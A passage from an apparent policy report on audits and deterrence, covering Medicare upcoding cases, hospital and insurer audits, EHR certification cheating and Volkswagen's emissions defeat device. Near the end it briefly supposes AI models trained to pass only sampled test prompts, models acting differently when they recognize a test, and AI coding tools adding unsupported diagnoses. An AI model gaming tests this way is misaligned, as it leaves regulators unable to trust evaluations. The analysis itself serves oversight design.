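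The threat seems to have worried some doctors more. A lead doctor reported a cardiologist's comment that people were reading about fraud cases in the newspaper and wanted to feel they weren't putting themselves at risk. Requests to code aortic atherosclerosis were causing "increasing discomfort". Doctors, not the managers who set the targets, had to sign the addenda. Osinek told executives in 2011 that more than half of the doctors felt forced to add diagnoses they had not considered or treated.

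Kaiser's own auditors found the problem long before prosecutors filed a complaint. The compliance office reported improper addenda in Southern California for 2011 and in Northern California for 2012. In 2015, Northern California's medical group reviewed more than 27,000 records in which doctors had used an addendum to add a diagnosis. About 75% of the diagnoses failed the review, including 79% of those for aortic atherosclerosis. The auditors judged nearly half of the aortic errors impossible to fix, which implies that some of the others were gaps in paperwork.

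The error rate in the 2016 audit was lower, around 60%, though the two audits may have covered different mixes of diagnoses. In 2017 the compliance office drew up a national plan to correct the coding of aortic atherosclerosis. This suggests some improvement, but it was slow. As late as January 2020, a doctor complained of repeated prompts to diagnose diabetes in patients who did not have it, and a manager acknowledged that the data mining was at fault.

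Before the settlement, the biggest known correction was in Colorado. In October 2013, a compliance manager warned the head of the region's program that its queries might look leading. The region kept using them, but in 2015 Kaiser deleted more than 10,000 of the program's diagnoses, and Medicare took back the payments for them. Taylor had sued in Colorado six months earlier, also under seal, so either the internal warnings or an investigation could have prompted the deletions.

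Elsewhere, Kaiser allegedly deleted the errors its compliance audits had sampled and kept submitting thousands of others like them. An audit with this result costs a company very little. If it samples 200 diagnoses out of 100,000 and finds that 150 are wrong, the company repays the money for those 150 and keeps the money for roughly 74,850 other wrong diagnoses. Applying the sample's error rate to all 100,000 would recover far more, but Medicare's attempts to require this after its own audits of insurers have met resistance in court.

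However, internal audits gave prosecutors evidence that Kaiser knew about the errors. The risk of creating such evidence may discourage voluntary audits, but Medicare requires insurers to monitor themselves and correct misconduct. Kaiser's experience suggests that such a rule can produce good information but little change.

### Other Medicare Advantage settlements

Kaiser was unusual in its size, but other insurers and medical groups have settled similar accusations.

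| Company | Alleged conduct | Settled | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Diagnoses added after visits, 2009–2018 | January 2026 | $556 million |
| The Villages Health System | False diagnosis codes, which it disclosed itself | August 2026 | More than $541.5 million |
| Cigna | Improper diagnoses from chart reviews and home visits | 2023 | $172 million |
| Complete Health | False diagnosis codes over three years | August 2026 | $14.1 million |
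| Monogram Health | Causing insurers to submit false diagnosis codes | August 2026 | $2.4 million |

The Villages, a Florida health system, reported its own conduct and was bankrupt when it settled, according to Law360's *Bankrupt Villages Health System Agrees To $541.5M FCA Deal*. Appel (2026) also reported the deal in *Florida health group pays $541M to settle false claims allegations*. Self-disclosure can shorten the enforcement lag because nobody has to wait for a whistleblower. But a bankrupt company may be unable to pay in full, and a settlement this large could lead other firms to conclude that self-reporting is dangerous. To judge whether that conclusion is right, they would need to know how much The Villages had been overpaid and how much more it might have owed had it stayed silent.

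Whistleblowers remain important in smaller cases. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations* that the settlement resolved a whistleblower's suit. Complete Health and Monogram provide care to insurers' members but are not insurers themselves. According to the Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Monogram Health Agrees to Pay $2.4M* (2026), Monogram's contracts could entitle it to more money from insurers depending on its patients.

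The government has also sued UnitedHealth Group over *one-way chart reviews*, according to the whistleblower law firm Constantine Cannon. In such a review, the insurer rereads patients' records to add diagnoses it missed but does not delete those the records don't support. Suppose a review finds 100 missing diagnoses and 100 unsupported ones, each worth $3,000. Correcting both leaves the insurer's payment unchanged. Correcting only the omissions brings in an extra $300,000, so the insurer is overpaid even if every diagnosis it adds is accurate.

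### From data mining to AI assistants

Kaiser's algorithms could flag a possible disease, but people usually wrote the query and the doctor wrote the addendum. Newer AI tools can find diagnoses, suggest them or fill them in automatically, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. An AI note-taking assistant that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's record could also write the text an auditor later uses to check the diagnosis. An auditor who has only the note may then find full support for a condition that nobody discussed.

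The inspector general warned about AI-generated prompts in February 2026, in the first compliance guidance specifically for Medicare Advantage since 1999, Snell & Wilmer reports. The guidance also covers home visits made mainly to collect diagnoses and failure to delete unsupported diagnoses. It recommends audits before and after insurers submit their data, closer oversight of vendors, and training on diagnostic prompts.

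This closely matches the alleged Kaiser system, but compliance guidance is advice and does not require a tool to pass a test before use. Snell & Wilmer expects regulators to reject cursory approval of AI prompts by doctors. Kaiser's experience supports that concern, since a Colorado manager told supervisors that doctors should spend no more than a minute on a query and said she could do two a minute herself.

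Prompting doctors can have a very large effect on coding. Kaiser's Northern California region used an algorithm to search for possible cachexia and sent the results to doctors. Its doctors added cachexia through addenda over 120 times as often as doctors in Kaiser's other two regions in the case, which had no such campaign. Those two regions together had nearly as many doctors as Northern California. Kaiser's reviewers examined the diagnoses that came from queries and found the documentation missing or contradictory more than 90% of the time.

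That comparison does not isolate the software's effect, because Northern California also offered financial incentives for finding cachexia. An AI tool without such incentives might have a much smaller effect. It might also make records more accurate, for example by adding a patient's kidney disease when a doctor adjusts the kidney medicine but forgets to record the disease. So if a clinic starts using an assistant and then records more or costlier diagnoses for similar patients (higher coding intensity), the increase alone doesn't show whether the new codes are false.

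A trial could measure how much the assistant makes coding more complete and how much it adds false diagnoses. Researchers could assign it to doctors at random, record all the visits with patients' consent, and ask clinicians who don't know which doctors had it to check whether the recording supports each diagnosis. They could then compare the numbers of supported and unsupported diagnoses in the two groups. The clinicians should also count diagnoses that the notes left out. If the assistant catches many omissions that raise payment and few that don't, its designers have probably tuned it for revenue, even if every diagnosis it adds is correct.

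Without a trial, an examiner could have read the list of conditions in Kaiser's search programs and seen that it included only conditions that raised Medicare's payments. That would have given Medicare a reason to check the programs' results years before the government's complaint, though it would not have proved any particular diagnosis false. A vendor's AI model may have no such list. If the vendor trained it on past claims and rewarded it for higher payments, the same bias could be spread across the model, and an examiner would have to find it by testing the model on patients whose true conditions are known.

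## Medicare's routine audits of hospitals and insurers

Medicare also checks some payments after making them, without waiting for a whistleblower. In one program, private contractors looked for unnecessary hospital admissions, and within a year hospitals began admitting fewer people. In another, officials check the diagnoses that insurers report for risk adjustment. At the start of 2026, they were only about to begin auditing payments for 2020.

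### Auditors on commission

Medicare usually pays a hospital the same fixed price for a stay, however short. For conditions that hospitals can treat either by admitting patients or by observing them as outpatients, admission brought in two to three times as much, though the two probably cost the hospital about the same. Officials considered paying less for short stays but, according to Shi's appendix to the study described below, feared that hospitals would respond by keeping patients an extra night. In 2011 they instead told four private firms, called recovery audit contractors, to start reclaiming payments for unnecessary admissions.

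*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2024) measured what followed. Each contractor covered its own group of states and used an algorithm to flag suspicious claims. A nurse or medical coder then asked the hospital for the patient's records. If the records didn't justify the admission, the hospital had to return the payment unless it won an appeal. It paid no further penalty, though contractors could refer suspected fraud to the authorities. The contractor earned 9 to 12.5% of what it reclaimed. Reclaimed payments rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012, or about $1 million per hospital.

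Hospitals complained that the auditors were too aggressive, and being paid on commission gave the auditors a reason to be. In 2011, 57% of the manual reviews found no error, though hospitals still had to retrieve the records for them. Another 37% found that Medicare had overpaid, and 6% that it had underpaid. Hospitals sued, and they appealed so many decisions that by mid-2014 about 800,000 appeals were waiting for administrative judges.

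Medicare paused almost all the audits that year. It also offered hospitals 68% of each disputed payment if they dropped all their appeals. Hospitals gave up almost 350,000 appeals in exchange for $1.5 billion. Audits of inpatient stays resumed in late 2015 on a much smaller scale.

### What hospitals did

Contractors targeted the claims most likely to contain errors, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. Shi instead compared 510 hospitals within 100 miles of a border between contractors' territories with their neighbors on the other side. In 2011, the contractor in the West audited an average of 3.3% of a hospital's admissions, compared with 1.4% in the South. One hospital in Oklahoma had an audit rate of 1.4%, while its neighbors in Kansas averaged 5.4%.

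A hospital might still attract audits because it looked suspicious. Shi therefore predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state, which reflects the contractor's habits rather than the hospital's own conduct.

An audit rate one percentage point higher in 2011 led a hospital to admit 1.1% fewer Medicare patients that year and 1.9% fewer in 2012. Stays of two days or less fell by 4.6% in 2012, while longer stays hardly changed. Short stays were still more than 2% lower in 2014 and 2015, although the audits had slowed sharply by then. The estimates for all admissions in those two years are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

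The table shows what one extra percentage point of auditing in 2011 was worth to Medicare by 2015 for an average hospital in Shi's sample. Settling the appeals reduced the money Medicare reclaimed but not the commissions, which it had already paid.

| | With the appeals settlement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions paid | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Payments reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Spending deterred | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
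| Saving per dollar of commission | $24 | $29 |
| Share of saving from deterrence | 89% | 72% |

Officials judged the program by the payments it reclaimed, which after the settlement came to less than $3 per dollar of commission. The return is probably somewhat lower than the table implies, because the table counts only commissions as a public cost and omits the cost of the many appeals that judges had to handle. Hospitals also spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Even so, the benefit is many times the cost. Under some strong assumptions, applying the estimates to all hospitals implies savings of about $9.3 billion from 2011 to 2015.

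### Whether patients suffered

A rule from 2013 let Shi test whether hospitals were turning away patients who needed to be admitted. The rule barred contractors from questioning any stay that crossed two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival. A patient who reached the emergency department at 11 p.m. would cross the second midnight after 25 hours, but one who arrived at 1 a.m. would need 47 hours. Stays that began just after midnight were therefore more likely to be audited, though the patients were otherwise much like those who arrived just before.

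Shi used records of Florida patients who arrived within three hours of midnight. After the rule took effect, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who came after midnight, relative to those who came before, and put them under observation instead. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. The same was true of moderately ill patients, whose chance of admission fell by as much as a quarter.

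Return visits are an imperfect measure of health, and the Florida records don't show deaths outside the hospital. A separate check of Medicare data found no rise in deaths, but Shi considers this result only suggestive because those data don't reliably identify emergency visits.

### Audits and the software hospitals bought

Hospitals can buy software that compares a patient's electronic record with the insurer's rules while the doctor is deciding whether to admit them. In 2010, 59% of hospitals had it. An audit rate one percentage point higher in 2011 made a hospital 2.2 points more likely to report installing or upgrading this software in 2012. The increase seems to have come from hospitals that didn't already have the software. Administrative costs rose by 1.5% in 2011 and then fell back, which fits a one-time investment better than the continuing burden of answering auditors' letters.

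The effect is modest but is direct evidence that firms change their systems when they expect audits. Other patterns in the data support this. Contractors rejected fewer claims from hospitals that already had the software in 2010. Within each territory, hospitals that lost more money to the audits were more likely to buy the software later. When the midnight rule took effect, most of the fall in admissions came from hospitals that already owned the software.

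A hospital could also use such software to write more persuasive records without changing whom it admits. One vendor promoted its product as a way to prevent denied claims and improve cash flow. But hospitals did admit fewer patients. They also recorded fewer diagnoses per admission, even though the patients they still admitted were presumably sicker. This drop in recorded diagnoses suggests that the audits reduced upcoding too.

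New software may also explain why admissions did not bounce back when the audits slowed, since a hospital has little reason to remove a system it has already paid for. Hospitals also had reason to expect the audits to return, because Medicare described the pause as temporary and contractors could look back three years. Admissions appear to have risen where the midnight rule gave hospitals firm protection from audits.

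### Why repayment was enough

Hospitals respond to audits more strongly than one would expect from the money at stake. Suppose a hospital knows that a patient needs only observation. If Medicare pays twice as much for an admission, but nothing when an auditor rejects it, admitting the patient is more profitable unless the chance of rejection is above 50%. If Medicare pays three times as much, the threshold is 67%. Even at the program's peak, contractors audited only 4% of admissions.

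Contractors targeted doubtful claims, so the risk of an audit for an unnecessary admission was well above 4%, and every audit took up staff time. But the main reason admissions fell may be that many of the unnecessary ones were not deliberate. A doctor who was unsure whether a patient needed to be admitted had little reason to find out while Medicare paid either way. Shi notes that the full drop in admissions took about two years, whereas crackdowns on fraud tend to cut billing almost at once. That delay suggests hospitals were learning to avoid mistakes.

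The study is therefore better evidence about careless misreporting than about a firm that has deliberately tuned its software to overcharge. Repayment alone also leaves a hospital with a loss, because it has already paid for the bed and the nurses, whereas an insurer that uses software to add false diagnoses has no such cost.

### Sampling an insurer's diagnoses

Medicare uses *risk adjustment data validation* (RADV) to check the diagnoses that insurers report. The Medicare agency, CMS, chooses some of the members in an insurer's contract and asks for their medical records. Coders then check whether the records support the diagnoses that raised the insurer's payment.

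The commission that advises Congress on Medicare estimated in January 2026 that the government pays private insurers $76 billion more than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare (Georgetown CHIR, *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*). Upcoding accounts for only part of that difference. In separate audits of one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan, the health department's inspector general found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

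CMS can't read every record, so it checks a sample. As with Kaiser's internal audits, the effect depends largely on whether the insurer also repays for errors outside the sample. Suppose a contract covers 50,000 members, each with one diagnosis worth $3,000 a year. Coders check 200 records and find that 20, or 10%, don't support the diagnosis. If the insurer repays only for those 20, it returns $60,000. If CMS extrapolates, it applies the 10% error rate to the whole contract and demands $15 million, 250 times as much.

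With a sample of 200, the true error rate in this example could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%. CMS could give the insurer the benefit of the doubt by using the low end of that range and still recover nearly $9 million.

The next table shows how much of the $15 million the insurer would keep, in today's money, if it can earn 10% a year and pays no interest. The last row is hypothetical.

| What the insurer repays | Result if it repays after 1 year | Result if it repays after 6 years |
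|---|---|---|
| Errors in the sample ($60,000) | Gain of $14.9 million | Gain of $15.0 million |
| Estimated errors in the whole contract ($15 million) | Gain of $1.4 million | Gain of $6.5 million |
| Twice the estimated errors ($30 million) | Loss of $12.3 million | Loss of $1.9 million |

An audit that recovers only the overpayments found in its sample barely deters misreporting, even if it is certain and quick. Extrapolating from the sample removes most of the insurer's gain if the audit comes promptly. If the audit comes after six years, the insurer still keeps more than 40% of the gain, so a slow program would also need a penalty.

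Without extrapolation, the audits may not be worth their cost, a question Mintz's *The RADV Odyssey* (2025) raises. If CMS checked 200 records in each of 550 contracts and found errors at the rate in this example, it would collect $33 million a year from the whole industry, or $300 for each record its coders read.

### Fifteen years of argument

CMS and the insurers have fought over extrapolation for about 15 years, according to WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025). For most of that time, CMS ran the audits only on a limited scale and fell years behind.

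In early 2023 Medicare issued a rule that allowed extrapolation for payments from 2018 onward. The rule also dropped the *fee-for-service adjuster*, an allowance for errors in Medicare's own data that would have reduced what insurers owed. Humana sued that September.

In 2025, while the case was pending, CMS announced that it would audit every eligible contract every year and clear its backlog of audits for payment years through 2024 by early 2026. It also planned samples of up to 200 records and shorter deadlines for insurers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025). The audits of 2019 payments alone covered about 550 contracts, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* (2025).

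On September 25, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the 2023 rule. A federal agency must let the public comment on a proposed rule, and the final version must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. The judge found that CMS had justified dropping the adjuster with reasoning that did not follow from its 2018 proposal. As Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025) points out, he did not decide whether the rule itself was sound.

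The government appealed in November 2025. Georgetown Law's case tracker, *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*, listed briefs through May 2026 but no decision. CMS may still have time to write a new rule and apply it to old payments, because insurers must keep their records for at least ten years.

Meanwhile, the audits remained slow. In January 2026, around when it had hoped to finish the backlog, CMS told insurers that it expected to begin auditing 2020 payments by February, according to EY (2026). Veradigm's *CMS Appeals Court Ruling on Medicare Advantage RADV* notes that CMS did not mention extrapolation in the notice.

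On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed changes to RADV as part of a broader rule against fraud. It estimated that the changes could bring in about $9 billion for each year of payments (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). CMS almost certainly intends to extrapolate, because without extrapolation, 200 records from each of 550 contracts would have to yield more than $80,000 apiece to reach that estimate. Ten years at that rate would come to $90 billion, the amount CMS expects the entire rule to save in a decade (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026). The audits may therefore account for most of the expected savings.

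Investors seem to have taken the threat seriously. Humana's shares fell 13% and UnitedHealth's fell 10% two days after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026). However, that article relies on a promotional news release, and other news may have contributed to the declines. The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027, and CMS has not yet collected any of this money.

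### Are insurers entitled to some errors?

The insurers mainly argue that Medicare decides how much to pay for each diagnosis using claims from traditional Medicare, and that some of the diagnoses in those claims are wrong too.

Suppose 100 patients in traditional Medicare have a certain disease on record, but only 90 have it. Each of the 90 costs an extra $3,000 to treat, and the other ten cost nothing extra. The average extra cost is $2,700 per recorded case, so Medicare pays insurers that amount for each one. An insurer with the same error rate also reports 100 cases, of which 90 are real. It receives $270,000, exactly the extra cost of treating those patients. If an audit takes back the money for the ten false cases, the insurer is left with $243,000 to cover $270,000 of extra care.

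The adjuster would prevent this by making insurers repay only for errors beyond the rate in traditional Medicare. America's Health Insurance Plans (2026), the industry's trade group, told the appeals court that omitting the adjuster violates sound actuarial practice. The group also objected that the public had no chance to comment on CMS's legal reasons for omitting it.

The government replies that the law's fair-pricing requirement governs how Medicare calculates payments and does not entitle an insurer to keep money for a diagnosis that the patient's record doesn't support. The *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supports the government.

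The insurers' arithmetic is right if errors in traditional Medicare lower the prices in this way, though data are needed to determine by how much. But it supports reducing the extrapolated repayment, not ending extrapolation. If the error rate in traditional Medicare were 4%, the insurer with 50,000 members and a 10% error rate would still owe for the other 6%, or $9 million.

An allowance would also weaken deterrence among the more accurate insurers. A company with a 2% error rate could let its software add false diagnoses until it reached 4% without repaying anything.

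### What carries over to AI developers

Hospitals changed their behavior because they expected frequent audits of recent claims, and because they lost money they had already spent on care when a claim was rejected. Audits of insurers have come years late and may recover only a tiny share of the payments made in error. It is hard to say how much RADV, the audit program for insurers, could deter misreporting, because CMS has never run it at the scale it announced in 2025.

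Sampling raises a similar problem when a regulator tests an AI model. If testers try 200 prompts and the model gives misleading answers to 20, the developer could train it to answer those 20 correctly without fixing the underlying fault. That would be like repaying only for the sampled diagnoses. To prevent this, the regulator would have to hold the developer responsible for the estimated error rate in ordinary use, then test again with new prompts.

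However, extrapolation is less reliable for AI models than for medical records. A random sample of an insurer's members represents all of them, and an audit doesn't change last year's records. Test prompts may differ from what users ask, and a model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by sampling real conversations, if privacy rules allowed it.

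AI could also make the dispute over extrapolation less important. According to EY, CMS told insurers in January 2026 that it still planned to buy an AI tool to help its human coders. If such a tool became accurate enough to read every record in a contract, CMS could reclaim each overpayment instead of estimating the total from 200 records. It could also finish audits within months of payment, rather than years.

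## eClinicalWorks and Volkswagen: software written to pass a test

Two upfront audits, one of medical records software and one of diesel cars, failed because the companies knew in advance what the tester would do.

### Sixteen drug codes

In 2009 Congress offered doctors money to replace paper charts with electronic records. A doctor could collect up to $43,720 from Medicare over five years, or up to $63,750 from Medicaid over six, but only by using software that an authorized body had certified. Vendors therefore needed a certificate to compete. eClinicalWorks, a private company in Massachusetts, was one of the largest of these vendors.

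Certified software had to send each electronic prescription with a code from RxNorm, a standard vocabulary that gives every drug, formulation and dose its own code. The codes let the pharmacy's computer identify what the doctor ordered. The testers checked this by following a script that called for prescriptions for 16 drugs. Vendors could read the script beforehand.

The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* alleges that eClinicalWorks typed those 16 codes directly into the software it submitted, instead of programming it to look up any code in the full database. The software passed, and the certifier approved it in July 2013. It passed again in May 2015, when the certifier retested it with the same 16 codes, though it still did not send RxNorm codes with customers' prescriptions. Most customers got the real function by August 2016, three years after the software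 was certified.

Until then the software used other drug codes, some of which did not match the drug named in the prescription. In March 2016 the company warned customers that a wrong code could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength.

Prosecutors also alleged ordinary defects that the test script was too narrow to expose, such as unreliable logs of what users did and drug-interaction checks that could stop working when a doctor customized a prescription. The law firm Ropes & Gray argued that the allegations read more like "hyper-technical critiques" of a complex program than like fraud. That is a reasonable view of some of the bugs, but it doesn't explain the decision to enter only the codes on the test.

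### The technician at Rikers Island

The certifier missed the shortcut twice, and the case began instead with Brendan Delaney, who helped install the software for New York City at the Rikers Island jails. KFF Health News' *Death By 1,000 Clicks* reports that Delaney noticed patients' medication lists left out current drugs and showed discontinued ones, and that he counted 1,884 lab tests whose results had never appeared. His lawyers, Phillips & Cohen (2017), quote him as saying that senior city health officials and investigators were indifferent to his warnings. He left his city job in 2011 and filed a False Claims Act suit on May 1, 2015.

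Delaney had left two years before the certification test, so he probably didn't see the company prepare for it, though he had seen the software fail in use. The federal investigation presumably uncovered the typed-in codes, since the complaint draws on the company's internal messages.

Owen Foster, a federal prosecutor in Vermont, came across the same software separately while defending the government in a malpractice case over a woman who died of a brain aneurysm. Her doctor had ordered a head scan through eClinicalWorks, but the order allegedly never left the system. Foster looked for similar problems and found user complaints and lawsuits around the country, KFF Health News reported.

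### What the company paid

eClinicalWorks settled in May 2017 for $155 million without admitting wrongdoing. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*, three founders shared liability with the company for nearly all of it. A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Delaney received about $30 million.

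By November 2016, 39,480 health care providers had used the software to apply for the incentives. The settlement comes to about $3,900 for each of them, while Medicare alone could pay a doctor more than ten times that. But the incentives went to doctors, who mostly didn't know about the problem, while the company gained by selling software. Without its sales figures, we can't tell whether the shortcut was profitable.

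The company also accepted five years of oversight. An independent organization had to assess its quality controls and report to the health department's inspector general twice a year. The company had to warn customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated software for free and let them move their data to a competitor without charge. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2017) required named executives, including the head of software development, to certify each year that their departments complied, which makes it harder for a manager to claim ignorance later.

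The oversight led to at least one penalty. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Records Software Company Pays CIA Stipulated Penalty* (2018), eClinicalWorks paid $132,500 in July 2018 for reporting safety problems late. The amount was less than a thousandth of the settlement, but the penalty came about a year into the agreement rather than several years after the violation.

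### Did the settlement deter other vendors?

Phillips & Cohen described the case as the first in which the government held a records vendor accountable for what it told its certifier. RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks Not the First EHR Vendor Nabbed by the Feds* reports that Farzad Mostashari, a former head of the federal office responsible for certification, wrote on Twitter that eClinicalWorks was not the only vendor to have misled customers and that the others "better clean up".

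Three more vendors later settled similar allegations. Comparing the dates of their alleged conduct with the first settlement, in May 2017, gives a rough test of whether that settlement deterred anyone.

| Vendor | Settled | Amount | Alleged cheating on certification | Other alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | May 2017 | $155 million | Test in 2013, retest in 2015 | Paying customers for referrals, 2011–2015 |
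| Greenway | February 2019 | $57.25 million | Test probably in 2013 | Paying customers for referrals |
| Practice Fusion | January 2020 | $145 million | Affected incentive claims for 2014–2017 | Alerts that drug companies paid for, 2014–2019 |
| NextGen | July 2023 | $31 million | Test in February 2013 | Rewarding customers for referrals, 2011–July 2017 |

Greenway's case closely resembles that of eClinicalWorks. In *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million to Settle False Claims*, the Justice Department accused Greenway of modifying the software it used in the test to deceive the certifier. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery notes that Greenway allegedly did this to be among the first vendors certified to the new standard. The government brought the case without a whistleblower, so prosecutors may have learned what to look for from the eClinicalWorks investigation. Greenway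 paid about twice the amount of the alleged false claims, according to a local report cited in Healthcare Innovation's *Greenway Health Hit with $57M Fine to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

NextGen allegedly built a temporary add-on that supplied missing functions during the test. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023) quotes a manager who wrote, "It was always hacked to pass". The company went ahead because a delay "would impact Sales". NextGen did not keep the add-on, so prosecutors could not establish exactly what it had done.

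Two nurses who used NextGen's software in South Carolina's prison system sued in November 2018. They received $5.58 million, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*. Commins (2023) reported in *NextGen Will Pay $31M to Settle False Claims Allegations* that NextGen denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid costly litigation. The settlement came more than ten years after the test.

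Practice Fusion told its certifier that users could export all their patients' records in a standard format, but several versions of its software could not do this. After certification it allegedly disabled the export feature, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Customers who wanted the data had to ask the company for it.

All the known cheating on tests took place before the 2017 settlement, so these cases can't show whether the settlement deterred anyone. They are better evidence of how vendors behaved before it, when the False Claims Act already applied but no vendor had yet paid for misleading a certifier. Several vendors took much the same shortcut at about the same time. They were all tested with a public script and were under pressure to get certified before their rivals.

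Practice Fusion's alerts are the main evidence from after 2017. The company let drug makers help design messages that its software showed to doctors during patient visits. It admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker for an alert intended to increase prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations* dates the contract for that alert to March 2016, but doctors kept receiving alerts designed with drug companies until 2019. The eClinicalWorks settlement had also covered kickbacks, though of a different kind, and Practice Fusion evidently didn't drop the alerts at once in response.

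NextGen's alleged rewards for referrals ended in July 2017, two months after eClinicalWorks settled over similar payments. NextGen may have stopped because of that settlement, but the prosecutors did not explain why their allegations end there.

eClinicalWorks itself faces a second whistleblower suit, over software certified from December 2017 to December 2021, mostly while it was under government oversight. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC*, a 2025 order, the judge rejected part of the company's request to end the case without a trial and granted the rest. The whistleblowers, three computer specialists who support medical practices, cite an estimate of up to $388 million in improper incentives. If they prove that the company misled its certifier again, the first settlement will have failed even as specific deterrence. So far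 nobody has proved it.

The lack of other cases about tests after 2017 is only weak evidence that vendors became more honest. NextGen's case took ten years from test to settlement, so a vendor that cheated in 2018 might not have settled yet.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognized a test

American rules limited diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. Volkswagen's engineers concluded in 2006 that they could not build a diesel car that met the limit and that enough Americans would buy, as the company admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The engineers instead designed software to cheat on the emissions test.

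In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds and hardly moves the steering wheel. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed the signals that Volkswagen's software used to detect a test: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. If these matched a test, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the software switched to a "road calibration", and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal level.

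In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag and other computer security researchers examined the code. The program stored upper and lower limits for how far a car should have traveled by each moment of a standard test. As long as the actual distance stayed between the limits, the program treated the drive as a test.

In 2014, Volkswagen began updating the cheating software in cars already on the road. The update used the angle of the steering wheel to distinguish tests from normal driving more accurately, but Volkswagen told regulators and customers that it was meant to make the cars work better.

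### The road tests that exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The engineers put portable equipment in three cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson and colleagues reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit.

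California's air regulator had tested the same two Volkswagens in its laboratory, where both passed. The conflicting results led it to investigate. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014, but further tests found that the recall had barely helped. The EPA and California then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it provided an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the cheating on September 3, 2015.

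Regulators had approved these cars in upfront audits for seven model years. But because Volkswagen needed to pass the audit again, regulators had the leverage to get a confession that might have taken years to get through a lawsuit.

By then Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States, including larger models with a related device, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the suspect software.

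### The cost, and why it did not deter

The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €32 billion in refits, fines and legal expenses. In the United States, it agreed in 2016 to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or fix cars and compensate their owners. In 2017 it agreed to pay a further $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The US settlement and penalties come to about $32,000 for each affected car sold there, more than many of the cars cost new.

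Delay weakened the threat of a penalty but can't explain why it failed. At a 10% discount rate, $32,000 per car due in ten years was worth about $12,000 in 2006. If Volkswagen expected to earn an extra $2,000 per car by cheating, an invented but generous figure, cheating would have looked profitable only if the company thought the chance of getting caught was below about 16%. The engineers and managers probably thought the chance was low, or cared more about launching the car than about a penalty the company might pay in a decade.

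They had a recent precedent. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over software that kept emissions low in the laboratory test and let them rise on the highway. The settlement did not deter Volkswagen, but it required the truck makers to measure emissions on the road. West Virginia University developed portable equipment for that work, and that equipment later helped to expose Volkswagen.

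Penalties for individuals came slowly. American judges sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017. In May 2025, almost ten years after the admission, a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, denies wrongdoing. His trial opened in September 2024, but the court halted it because of his health.

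In August 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in a civil case about Volkswagen cars, that a regulator's approval of a vehicle doesn't exempt the carmaker from compensating buyers for an illegal device. This matters for upfront audits because a certificate that protected its holder from later suits would make cheating on the test more valuable. In October 2025 a trial opened in London over similar claims against five other carmakers, all of which deny cheating.

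### Europe's on-road tests

Most of the affected cars were in Europe, where cars from many manufacturers emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The German Environment Agency estimated in 2017 that diesel cars approved under Euro 6, then the newest standard, emitted an average of 507 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer on German roads, compared with a limit of 80. Much of the excess came from cars without Volkswagen's device. Some manufacturers reduced emission controls in cool weather and argued that this protected the engine.

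From September 2017 the EU required new models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory, and from September 2019 the rule covered all new cars. A tester drives the car for 90 to 120 minutes through town, countryside and motorway with portable equipment attached. Traffic and weather make every trip different, so a car can't recognize the test by comparing its speed with a fixed schedule.

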